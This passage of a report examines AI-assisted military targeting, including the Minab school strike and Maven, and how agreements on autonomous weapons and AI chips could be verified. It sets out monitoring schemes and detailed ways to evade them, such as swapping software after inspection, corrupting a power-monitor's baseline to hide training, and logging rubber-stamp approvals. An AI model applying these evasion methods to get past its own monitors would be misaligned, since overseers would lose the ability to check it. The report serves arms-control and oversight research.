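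Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nobody has seriously disputed this, but it was his own assessment rather than testimony, and it doesn't show how carefully that person considered the decision.

Outsiders knew before the war that the military had Maven, and Admiral Cooper confirmed in March that the military was using AI in the campaign. The later evidence matters for the other two claims.

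| Period | Main evidence | Strike-level use | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Officials blame old data and human error | Unresolved, since the officials discussed the cause of the error, not every tool involved | Unresolved: officials didn't know why the data went unchecked |
| June and July | The analyst's note and the ignored warnings | No new evidence | Evidence that people checked the data badly, but nothing about how they checked software |
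| September | Bloomberg's sources describe Maven's recommendation | Probable, though it depends on unnamed officials | Some evidence, since staff trusted Maven too much, but no figure for the time they spent |

The CNN and Bloomberg reports are harder to reconcile on human review. CNN's sources said senior commanders knew the data was old and went ahead, while Bloomberg's sources described staff who thought the software would catch old data. Both could be accurate, since a commander can knowingly skip a check that a junior officer believes a program has done. The difference matters in law. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. Commanders who dismissed warnings fit that description, but an officer who honestly thought Maven had checked the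 record seems closer to careless.

The mission had to infer this awareness from outside because the United States did not reply to its three letters. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The State Department said it gave them no credibility. Neither response explained how the school became a target.

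Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the Times, CNN and AP describe an old entry for a building and mention no commander. If the Reuters detail is right, someone had added recent information to the Minab file, and the stale database would explain less of what happened. The detail needs a second source before anyone relies on it.

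### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. Central Command kept them, and a US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. By comparison, in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details.

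In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has given no public answer, citing the investigation. Later requests from Congress were mostly for the investigation's findings. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that some two dozen Democratic senators wanted an unclassified account of what happened, what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

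On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide the report's release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon still had not published it a month after the elections.

Publishing the inquiry's findings might not settle whether AI played a role. The inquiry did examine software, unlike the American casualty reviews that did not cover it. But a public summary could accurately attribute the strike to "outdated intelligence" without answering the House Democrats' question.

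Maven's own history of the Minab entry, if the military kept one, could settle whether the software influenced the choice of the school. It would need to include the date the site entered the system, the database it came from, its position on the list before and after Maven's ranking, and who opened the entry and when. If the site was already near the top of Central Command's own list, Maven's recommendation changed little, but if the ranking moved it up from far down the list, the software helped to choose the school.

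The history should also include what the screen showed about the age of the data. If a warning was visible and an officer approved the target within seconds, the target was reviewed in name only. If the warning disappeared when the record moved from the old database into Maven, the officer may have seen no sign that the data was old, and whoever connected the two systems would be partly at fault.

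## Inspecting weapons and software by agreement

The UN mission had to investigate the Minab strike from outside. An inspector whom a state has agreed to admit could examine a working weapon instead of fragments, ask an engineer to explain the wiring, and return later to check for changes.

In 2021, Mittelsteadt proposed a scheme for agreed inspections of machines such as military drones. It would support rules that reserve certain decisions for humans, above all the decision to use force. Engineers would still need to test the scheme, which he called "a list of possibilities, not answers".

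### Opening only part of a drone

A drone contains many smaller systems, such as those for navigation, fuel, cameras and weapons release. Reading all their code would take an inspector a very long time and expose secrets unrelated to the rule she is checking. Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, the owner therefore opens only the parts relevant to that rule, called verification zones. The rest, called quarantine zones, stay closed. The inspector assumes that every closed zone contains AI and checks only whether a command from one could reach an open zone.

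Suppose two states agree that their missile-carrying drones will fire only on a person's command. The weapons release system is the open zone. The inspector reads its code to check that it contains no AI, lists every wire and software channel that can carry instructions to it, and traces each one to its source. The drone passes if every firing command comes from an open system that a person operates. It fails if a channel leads to the closed camera software, even if that software is harmless, because the inspector cannot rule out that an AI is giving the order.

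Many existing drones would probably fail because their systems are closely interconnected. Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that every instruction to the release system must pass through. It could let a navigation AI send coordinates but not the command to fire. The inspector would then need to understand only this program. Engineers could also leave out the wire between the navigation AI and the release system.

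The owner has to let the inspector examine the operator's console as well as the drone, because a firing command that arrives by radio looks the same whether a person or a program at the ground station sent it. Even then, the inspector can establish only that a person has to press the button, not that the person checks the target first.

The scheme also suits drones that carry missiles better than drones that attack by crashing into their targets. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia was of the second kind and had no separate weapon to release. In such a drone, the steering is the system that uses force, so the owner would have to open the guidance code to inspection, and that code may be what it most wants to hide.

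Mittelsteadt expects states to make these changes gradually, as they design new weapons. He points out that the United States was still carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years after joining it.

### Looking for AI chips

A less intrusive check is to look for AI chips and see what they control. If the release system has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. Investigators draw similar conclusions from wreckage, where parts may have burned, but an inspector with an intact drone can see all the connections.

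Mittelsteadt recommended this check only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI. They are usually slower, but may be fast enough for a small drone. He thought the check would work better on large, expensive weapons that have to react quickly. He cited a McKinsey estimate that within five years, 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI, which would make them easier to identify.

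Even finding a chip may not prove that a weapon uses AI for targeting, as the Jetson Orins in Russian drones showed, so the inspector would still have to trace what the chip controls. The two states would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip, since many modern processors contain both ordinary and AI circuits.

### New software after the inspectors leave

A permitted drone and a forbidden one can be the same machine running different software. The day after an inspector approves a fleet, a technician could load a new version of the checkpoint program that lets the camera software fire, and the drones would look the same as before. Lamberth and Scharre observe that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile or uranium enrichment plant. They conclude that intrusive inspections will remain a weak option until states can solve this problem. A weapon like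 the Patriot doesn't even need new software, because its operator can switch it to automatic fire.

Surprise visits would help in peacetime. If the owner had altered 1% of a large fleet, an inspector who checked 300 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But if the owner planned to load the forbidden software on the first day of a war, the inspector would find nothing before then.

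The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze thought verification was good enough if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A rival might get months of warning from a missile factory but only minutes from a software update, so even a perfect record of past inspections would do little to reassure it in a crisis.

### Hashing the approved code

Inspectors could detect a software swap by recording a hash of the approved code. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common method reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. After approving a drone, an inspector would compute and keep the hash of its code. On her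 next visit she would compute it again, and a different result would mean that someone had changed the code.

The mathematics is the best-tested part of the scheme, and the difficulties come from using it on a weapon. Bitcoin depends on the same mathematics, so anyone who broke it could make an enormous amount of money.

A matching hash shows that the code is unchanged, not that it is safe, so the inspector must have understood the code when she approved it. She also needs a trustworthy way to compute the hash. If she relies on the drone to report its own hash, altered software could send back the old value. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a device that would regularly hash the drone's code and broadcast the result, but he calls it theoretical. The device would need direct access to the drone's memory, and protection against tampering by an owner who has the drone in a hangar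 for months.

Routine updates cause another problem, because fixing a typo changes the hash as completely as letting the camera software fire the weapon. An army that updates its drones every week would need weekly inspections, or false alarms would soon make the hash checks useless. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could lead other states to assume that the owner was breaking the agreement.

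They suggest instead that engineers could fix the approved functions in hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite. Cheating would then mean replacing a part in every drone, which takes longer and is easier for an inspector to discover. But the owner would also have to replace the part to correct an honest mistake.

Inspectors can learn about the code from the inspection, though not from the hash. If an inspector notices a flaw in the release system, her government will know that every drone with the same hash has that flaw. A device that broadcasts hashes would also reveal when the owner updates its fleet, and its signal could help an enemy find the drones. Mittelsteadt accepts that arms control may require a state to give up some cybersecurity. Rivals would have to negotiate over whether to accept that loss.

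He also considers scrambling the code so that it still runs but nobody can read it. Inspectors could keep a copy and compare it with the drone's code later. But when he wrote, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that the best scrambling techniques took only about a day to crack.

### Monitoring a machine's emissions

Electronic devices give off faint electromagnetic radiation when they run code. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting an inspected drone with a sensor that learns the drone's normal radiation pattern and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. Inspectors would then return to find out why. The sensor would not need to read any code, and the radiation from a complex machine is too jumbled to reveal much about its design.

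He cites DARPA-funded research that detected more than 99% of malware intrusions in embedded systems, the small computers built into other machines. Detection is harder on a military drone because its emissions change as its circuits age, and because power lines or jamming equipment can interfere with the sensor. A drone at the front may encounter jamming on every mission.

A more recent experiment measured electric current instead of radiation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power supply cable of one data-centre chip, an Nvidia H200. Running a small AI model or sitting idle counted as permitted use, and training a model counted as forbidden use. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted use.

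The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This success depended on an accurate baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. An inspector would notice that at once, but would not notice that the owner had corrupted the baseline. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run. The detector still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so the alarm would have seemed to work in a simple test. A state could do the same with a drone by running the forbidden targeting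 code while inspectors recorded the baseline.

Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, and the chip's owner did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The result is also hard to apply to weapons because the detector had to distinguish training a model from running one, which are very different kinds of work for a chip. On a drone, the permitted navigation program and the forbidden target selector might both be trained models analysing camera images. The detector also flagged a permitted type of work, reading prompts, when Kimpson left it out of the baseline, which gives some reason for hope. But an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which in war could just be loading a new map.

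### Limits on size, payload and numbers

States could also agree on limits that inspectors can check without knowing what a weapon's software does. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting physical features that others can see and the owner cannot easily change, such as a weapon's size, weight, range or payload. For example, governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones were autonomous.

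Several Cold War treaties worked like this, limiting whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. When inspectors did have to tell similar weapons apart, they could sometimes measure a physical difference. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Inspectors have no comparably reliable measurement for distinguishing two drones that differ only in their code.

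A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones, but much harder to agree on. Russia and Ukraine rely heavily on small drones with human pilots, and neither is likely to give them up to stop a few drones from choosing their own targets. Lamberth and Scharre find that states resist limits on weapons with high military value. A cap on numbers would restrict armies less, but they could easily hide small drones or arm civilian ones after the count.

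Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules about behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship should act near other ships. Other navies could see whether the ship complied, regardless of what software it ran. But the owner could change the ship's behaviour with a software update, and the approach doesn't work for software whose effects outsiders can't observe, such as a program used in a headquarters to rank targets.

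### Chips that report on their own work

Most of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. For instance, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale development and deployment, and includes methods for finding hidden weaknesses in hardware and protecting whistleblowers. Such agreements are attractive because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide.

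*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposal to put an extra processor beside an AI chip in a protective casing. The processor would monitor the chip's work and produce statements that others could verify, for example about how much computing a training run had used. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tried to open the casing, the device could disable itself.

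Aarne and Petrie discuss using such devices to prove that a military drone keeps a human involved, but call the idea "still quite speculative". Somebody would first have to turn the commitment into a rule that a chip can check. The owner could also swap the drone's computer for an unrestricted one when war began. This is the same problem as changing the software, though it takes more work. A chip also can't easily detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is delivering parcels or bombs.

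Weapons are harder to police than data centres because the suggested factory checks would probably miss small batches. If inspectors thoroughly test one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. A state would need a large number of compromised chips to train a huge model in secret, whereas one that wanted 100 uninspected drones would need to hide only 100 devices.

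Computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. The table gives five of the ratings and describes what each method could contribute to an inspection of targeting software.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Use for targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready now | Can reveal which computers a headquarters has, and their contents if the owner opens them |
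| Monitoring electricity use | Ready now for rough detection | Can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is computing |
| Counting a chip's operations | Needs research and development | Could measure how much computing was done, but not its purpose |
| Proof of how someone trained a model | Needs research and development | Could confirm a model's origin, but not how officers used it |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | Could disable a chip, but would provide no evidence about a strike |

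The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop these methods, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Security features that work in a guarded data centre may also fail in a device that an adversary has time to take apart. Researchers are still finding flaws in the protected areas of small embedded processors.

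In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible. They argue that states can often make up for this by allowing more access, such as physical inspections of data centres.

### Targeting software on ordinary computers

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, propose limiting and monitoring computing power only for military AI, which would spare civilian companies the cost of regulation. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

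There are good reasons to doubt that monitoring computing power would work for targeting, because some targeting software might need very little. As a rough example, suppose a program scores each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on 1,000 clues, using one multiplication and one addition per clue. That takes 4.6 billion operations (2.3 million × 2,000), which an ordinary laptop can perform in a few seconds. Nobody has published how much computing Lavender used, but even a system that needed a million times as much as this example would use only about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models that pose systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations of training, about two billion times more.

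Image recognition and language models need more computing power, mostly for training. Lamberth and Scharre note that running a trained model takes far less, so limits on computing power are much less effective once a model exists. An army can then run image recognition on a cheap module like the Jetson Orin, or download a language model like DeepSeek's. The proposals for data centres allow such gaps because they mainly target the most powerful models. Aarne and Petrie, for example, think an agreement could probably exempt gaming chips, although the best of them are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips.

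Limiting only military AI is also difficult when an army uses a civilian product, such as Claude in the Maven Smart System. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI to include systems that armed forces use, so their limit would apply to Claude. But capping the computing used to train Claude would restrict a civilian company, which they want to avoid. A cap that counted only the military's own computers would leave out most of the computing behind the product.

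The same difficulty arises after training when customers share machines. The Microsoft services that the Israeli army used on intercepted calls also handle other customers' business documents. An inspector who measured the chips' current or counted their operations might be able to tell that a language model was running, but not whether it was translating an invoice or an intercepted call that would put someone on a target list.

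More access would help here, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, but inspectors would need to get into the headquarters. An inspector who saw the software, its data and its settings could confirm that the force had a particular system and what it could do. In wartime she would probably also see live targets, which no army would willingly show an enemy. The owner could also move the software before she arrived, as Unit 8200 apparently did with its recordings in 2025.

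Even an inspector with full access to the code would not learn how officers had used it. If she had read every line of Maven in May 2026, she could have learned how it ranked targets, but not how long anyone had looked at the Minab school's entry in February. She would need a record made at the time to find that out, and hashing could protect that record from later changes just as it protects a drone's code.

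## Sealed records that show who decided

Eight years before Mittelsteadt published his scheme, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed hashing the records of attacks. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a treaty against autonomous weapons. Their treaty would still let people fire from armed drones by remote control, so inspectors would need a way to tell those attacks from autonomous ones. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a drone's software had no autonomous setting, so they proposed checking after an attack whether a person had controlled it.

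### From the trigger to the audit

Suppose an operator at a control station fires a missile from a drone at the rocket truck in the earlier example. The proposal then works as follows:

1. The station records what the operator's screen displayed, every command, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It adds codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which could come from physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
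2. A tamper-resistant device at the station computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.
3. A second glass box, on the drone, stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Immediately afterward, the station sends its hash and time to the drone's box over the radio link.
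5. An international treaty body collects the hashes, while the force keeps the records.
6. Months later, the body chooses some attacks and asks the force for their records. It computes each hash again and compares it with the one it collected.

A command has to come before the launch it causes, so if the drone's box records a launch with no earlier command, nobody at a registered station ordered the launch. If the drone's box contains the station's hash, the drone and the station were in contact at about the time of the attack.

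Under the 2013 proposal, the treaty body could request a record only when it had evidence of a violation. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would also let it request records of attacks chosen at random. He expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer affect the fighting. He notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

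The glass boxes compute the hashes immediately, but the treaty body might collect them only at periodic inspections. Until then, a technician who defeated a box's protection could replace both the record and its hash. Once the treaty body has its own copy of the hash, an altered record would no longer match it. Altmann suggests that each state could gather its hashes on a national server so that the body could download them more often.

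### What a rival could learn from the hashes

Each character of a 64-character hash has 16 possible values, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. A force that wanted to swap a damaging record for a harmless one would need a harmless version with the same hash. At a trillion attempts a second, finding one would take more than 10⁵⁷ years.

Since nobody can reverse a hash, a rival could only guess at a record and see whether its hash matched. It could not realistically guess every pixel of a video, but a short text entry is easier to guess. If the rival knew everything in the entry except whether software had recommended the target, it could hash a "yes" version and a "no" version and see which matched. The force can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing the number only in an audit.

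A rival who stole the treaty body's database could use the times stored with the hashes to count a force's drone attacks hour by hour, including attacks the rival had not noticed or had blamed on someone else. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. More frequent downloads would make the information fresher. To avoid the leak, a force could combine each day's hashes and times into a single hash and send only that. Changing any record later would still change the day's hash, but the treaty body wouldn't know how many attacks to expect until the force handed over the list.

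### How many attacks to audit

If a share *f* of all attacks broke the rule, the chance that one randomly chosen attack complied with it is 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* chosen attacks all complied is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

**1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ**

| Share of attacks in breach | Chance of finding one in 60 audits | Chance of finding one in 300 audits |
|---|---|---|
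| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of audits. Sixty audits are therefore enough to catch a force that often lets its drones choose targets, even in a very large campaign, but not one that does so rarely. If drones chose the targets in 1% of 13,000 attacks, there would be 130 violations, and 60 audits would more likely than not miss them all.

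These figures hold only if every attack is on the list and auditors always recognise a violation. If auditors recognised only half the violations they saw, 60 audits would have a 78% chance of exposing a 5% share and a 26% chance of exposing a 1% share. If the force kept all its forbidden attacks off the list, auditors would have no chance of exposing them, however many records they opened.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on suspicious attacks. Altmann suggests looking for very fast reactions and for swarms that split into more independent groups than the force could plausibly have operators for. If one in ten such attacks broke the rule, auditing 60 of them would find a violation 99.8% of the time. The body would still need some random audits, because otherwise a force could safely break the rule in attacks that didn't look suspicious.

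Crashes and enemy fire also destroy records. If 5% were lost this way, 60 audits would find three records missing on average. A force that broke the rule in 1% of its attacks could claim that those records were among the losses. The treaty would need to require backup copies or proof of each loss.

### Ways to cheat

Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Some methods are easy to foresee.

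The simplest way to evade the system is to use a drone without a glass box. The treaty would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but an unregistered drone's attacks wouldn't appear in the list of hashes, so the treaty body would need an independent list of attacks, such as those that casualty recorders keep. Finding a hash from the time of a strike wouldn't be enough, because a busy force might produce one every few minutes. The treaty body would have to ask which hash belonged to that strike and then examine the record. If the force handed over the record of another attack, comparing the buildings in the video with those at the site could expose the substitution.

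A force could also produce a genuine record of a meaningless approval. For example, software might pick a truck as the target and turn on a light, prompting a soldier to press a button. The video would show a real soldier pressing it, the times would be in the right order, and the hash would match. But a matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since someone made it, not that the record was complete or truthful.

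Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this problem. They asked whether an operator with only one group of targets in view could just say "Go", and suggested requiring one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. They also conceded that it is hard to prove who gave a command. A soldier could borrow an officer's key, for example.

Drones that destroy themselves in the attack are harder to cover. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before impact, and that the station then compute both hashes. But auditors would not have a separate record from a box on the drone, and the method depends on a link that the enemy is probably trying to jam. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the drone follows the truck and hits it. To an auditor, this could look much like an attack in which the drone chose the truck after losing contact.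 Most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine use for attacks are of this kind, so the scheme is weakest for the most common type. Altmann says the rules for these drones still have to be worked out.

Investigators can use wreckage as an independent check on the attacker's records. If investigators recovered a drone that had never had a receiver or a fibre-optic cable, a record of a pilot steering it to the target would have to be false. Kallenborn notes that states may also intercept orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons, which they could compare with the records.

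In 2024 Altmann said that engineers could begin testing the glass boxes and their communications in simulations. Tests on real weapons would need governments' help, and he suggested following the example of Britain and Norway, which have practised verifying nuclear disarmament together. No army is known to have tried the full scheme. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is persuading states that a ban on autonomous weapons is in their own interest. He considers cost and technology smaller obstacles because most of the software already exists.

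### A log for software that recommends targets

Gubrud and Altmann designed their proposal for weapons. It requires a commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on "machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". An officer who approved a target because Maven recommended it would fail that standard. A force that used sealed records for decision-support software would have to accept that officers rely on the software's output to some extent, and record how they do so.

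Recording would also have to start much earlier. A drone's record can begin moments before the operator selects a target, but a program may recommend a building weeks before anyone bombs it. The force would need to add an entry to an audit log whenever software or a person changed the target's file. Each entry could include the hash of the one before it, so nobody could later remove or insert an entry without breaking the chain. The log would have to include recommendations that officers rejected as well as those they approved.

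*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs are older than current AI systems, and describes a civilian system that links batches of records about AI decisions in a similar chain. That system doesn't yet have outside witnesses to confirm the records. Unless someone else holds a hash, an owner with full control of the system might rebuild the whole chain.

Deciding what to put in the log is harder. In a test of civilian software that controls what AI agents may do, *Brain API* (2026) compared a record of the whole decision with an ordinary approval log, kept by a program that receives one proposed action and accepts or rejects it. An auditor could answer all six questions using the fuller record, but only two using the approval log. Two of the questions the auditor could not answer from the approval log were about alternatives, which the approving program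 never received.

An officer who sees one recommended target and a button marked "approve" is in much the same position. The log of her approval would not show that the software had ranked another building almost as high, or that it had evaluated the possibility that the first one was a school. The comparison is limited, however, because nobody can recalculate an officer's judgement from a record. With the fuller record, an auditor could work out which action the software should have chosen, and this succeeded for ten decisions out of ten, because the software followed a fixed rule of taking the highest-ranked option that policy allowed.

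Other designs record more about people. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a log that would keep every prompt, model call and human decision. Serious actions that are hard to reverse would need a named person's approval and a written justification. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes a military assistant that watches for movement around a camp and logs all its reports and everything the user does.

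The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) makes recommendations for military AI in general, based on contributions from 49 specialists. It advises armed forces to log the targeting process and to collect data as an aircraft's black box does, including how events looked to the people involved. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) says users should be able to see how current the underlying data is.

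Together, these designs and the failures in Gaza and Minab suggest six fields that a log would need.

| Field | What an auditor could find out | Where designs or guidance cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a known fault affected this target | The cybersecurity design logs model calls, and The AutoPractices Project wants updates to be traceable |
| Recommendation | What the software proposed, and with what score or rank | The reconnaissance design logs every report |
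| Age of the data | Whether the officer could have seen that a source was old | The ICRC wants users to see it, which is not the same as logging what they saw |
| Time spent | How long the officer had the file open | An auditor could calculate it if the log timed each user action |
| Alternatives seen | Whether the officer had other options or conflicting evidence | Missing from the ordinary log in the *Brain API* test |
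| Approver | Who accepted the recommendation, and why | The cybersecurity design requires it for the most serious actions |

The public does not know whether Maven or Lavender records any of these fields. Even if they do, Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that casualty reviewers would not see those fields. According to the AutoPractices Project, there are still no transparency standards for the design, data and models of these systems.

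Two American bills from June 2026 would require some of the fields. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Kirsten Gillibrand, covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. It would require logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" but leaves the Pentagon to decide what is sufficient. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Adam Schiff, is more specific, listing target selection data, the logic of the decision and what the operators did. But it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover a separate program such as Maven. Neither record-keeping clause requires the Pentagon to give anyone else a hash.

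The Senate proposals also focus on technical failures. Just Security found that few of them specifically require reports when people rely too heavily on software. If Maven worked as designed in February and staff at Central Command trusted it too much, Minab might not count as an incident under some of these rules.

Outside auditors of decision-support software would also need a rule to check against, since no treaty forbids such software. A force could promise to check every recommendation against a second source not generated by AI alone, as one of the House bills would require. Auditors could then count the approvals that lacked such a source, and the arithmetic would be the same as for drone attacks.

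### Approval without judgement

An officer could fill in all six fields without thinking about the target. The ICRC warns that someone who attacks solely because of a program's output is acting as "a human rubber stamp". It attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when other information contradicts it, especially under pressure. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that armed forces can formally meet the requirement for a human in the loop while their incentives and resistance to accountability undermine it. Human Rights Watch fears that the protection of civilians will gradually weaken as states accept a statistical score in place of a legal judgement.

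*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* points out that the European Union's AI Act covers automatic record-keeping and human oversight in separate articles, and that a log alone does not satisfy the oversight article. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not require any army to keep such a log.

Time spent on a decision is an ambiguous measure of care. An officer may approve a target in 20 seconds after studying the building for an hour on another system, or leave a file open for ten minutes while away from the desk. Officers can also receive relevant information outside the software. The reconnaissance design lets its user bypass the assistant when, for example, a scout reports something by radio. An auditor would see that the user had overruled the software but might not know why.

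Auditors can learn more from hundreds of approvals than from one. Suppose a program is wrong about 10% of its targets, the rate that officers reported for Lavender, and a careful reviewer catches half the errors. That reviewer should reject about 5% of the recommendations. Her chance of rejecting none out of 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a log with no rejections would be strong evidence that she was not checking carefully. This test works only if the auditor has a reasonable estimate of the program's error rate. The ICRC recommends reviewing after an operation both how reliable the outputs were and how users responded to them, which would provide the error rate and the rejection rate.

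Once officers know that auditors count rejections and minutes, they can reject an occasional target and leave files open longer. A test that used planted errors would be harder to cheat. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. An army could add known mistakes, such as a school with an old military label, to the queue of recommendations, as long as someone removed each one before it reached an aircrew. If an officer approved nine out of ten of them, her review would be nominal, however long she had kept the files open.

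## What adversaries could agree to show each other

An army could keep complete logs and test its officers with planted errors without showing anyone the results. It would be least willing to show them to an enemy, who could use them to plan an attack.

### Why a deal is hard to strike

Arms limits could save both sides money, yet states rarely agree to them. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove this fear by allowing inspections. They argue that states often refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

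A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned for military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains and losses, the first state can be kept to a deal if:

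**(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides by preventing an arms race or a war. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapon, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the weapon appears or the other side notices the attempt.

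With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal is possible if the watcher has at least a one-in-three chance of noticing. Software makes this harder. If cheating costs nothing because the army already has the program, the required chance rises to 44%. If the army can also switch programs fast enough to raise λ to 0.25, the right side is 12.5 while the left side cannot exceed 10, so even perfect monitoring would fail. Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheat makes only modest progress in each period, which gives the other side time to react, but that assumption does not fit an army that can load forbidden targeting software overnight.

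The second condition is just as hard to meet for targeting software. An inspector who saw the live targets on a headquarters screen could often work out which phones and agents the information came from. Her government might value that knowledge more than the agreement.

A state can fear that inspections will help its enemies even when it is complying. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An army's refusal to open its targeting software to a rival is therefore only weak evidence that it has broken a rule.

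### Software that looks like everything else

Some technologies make the problem worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and inspections give away more when the technology is widely used.

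| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections |
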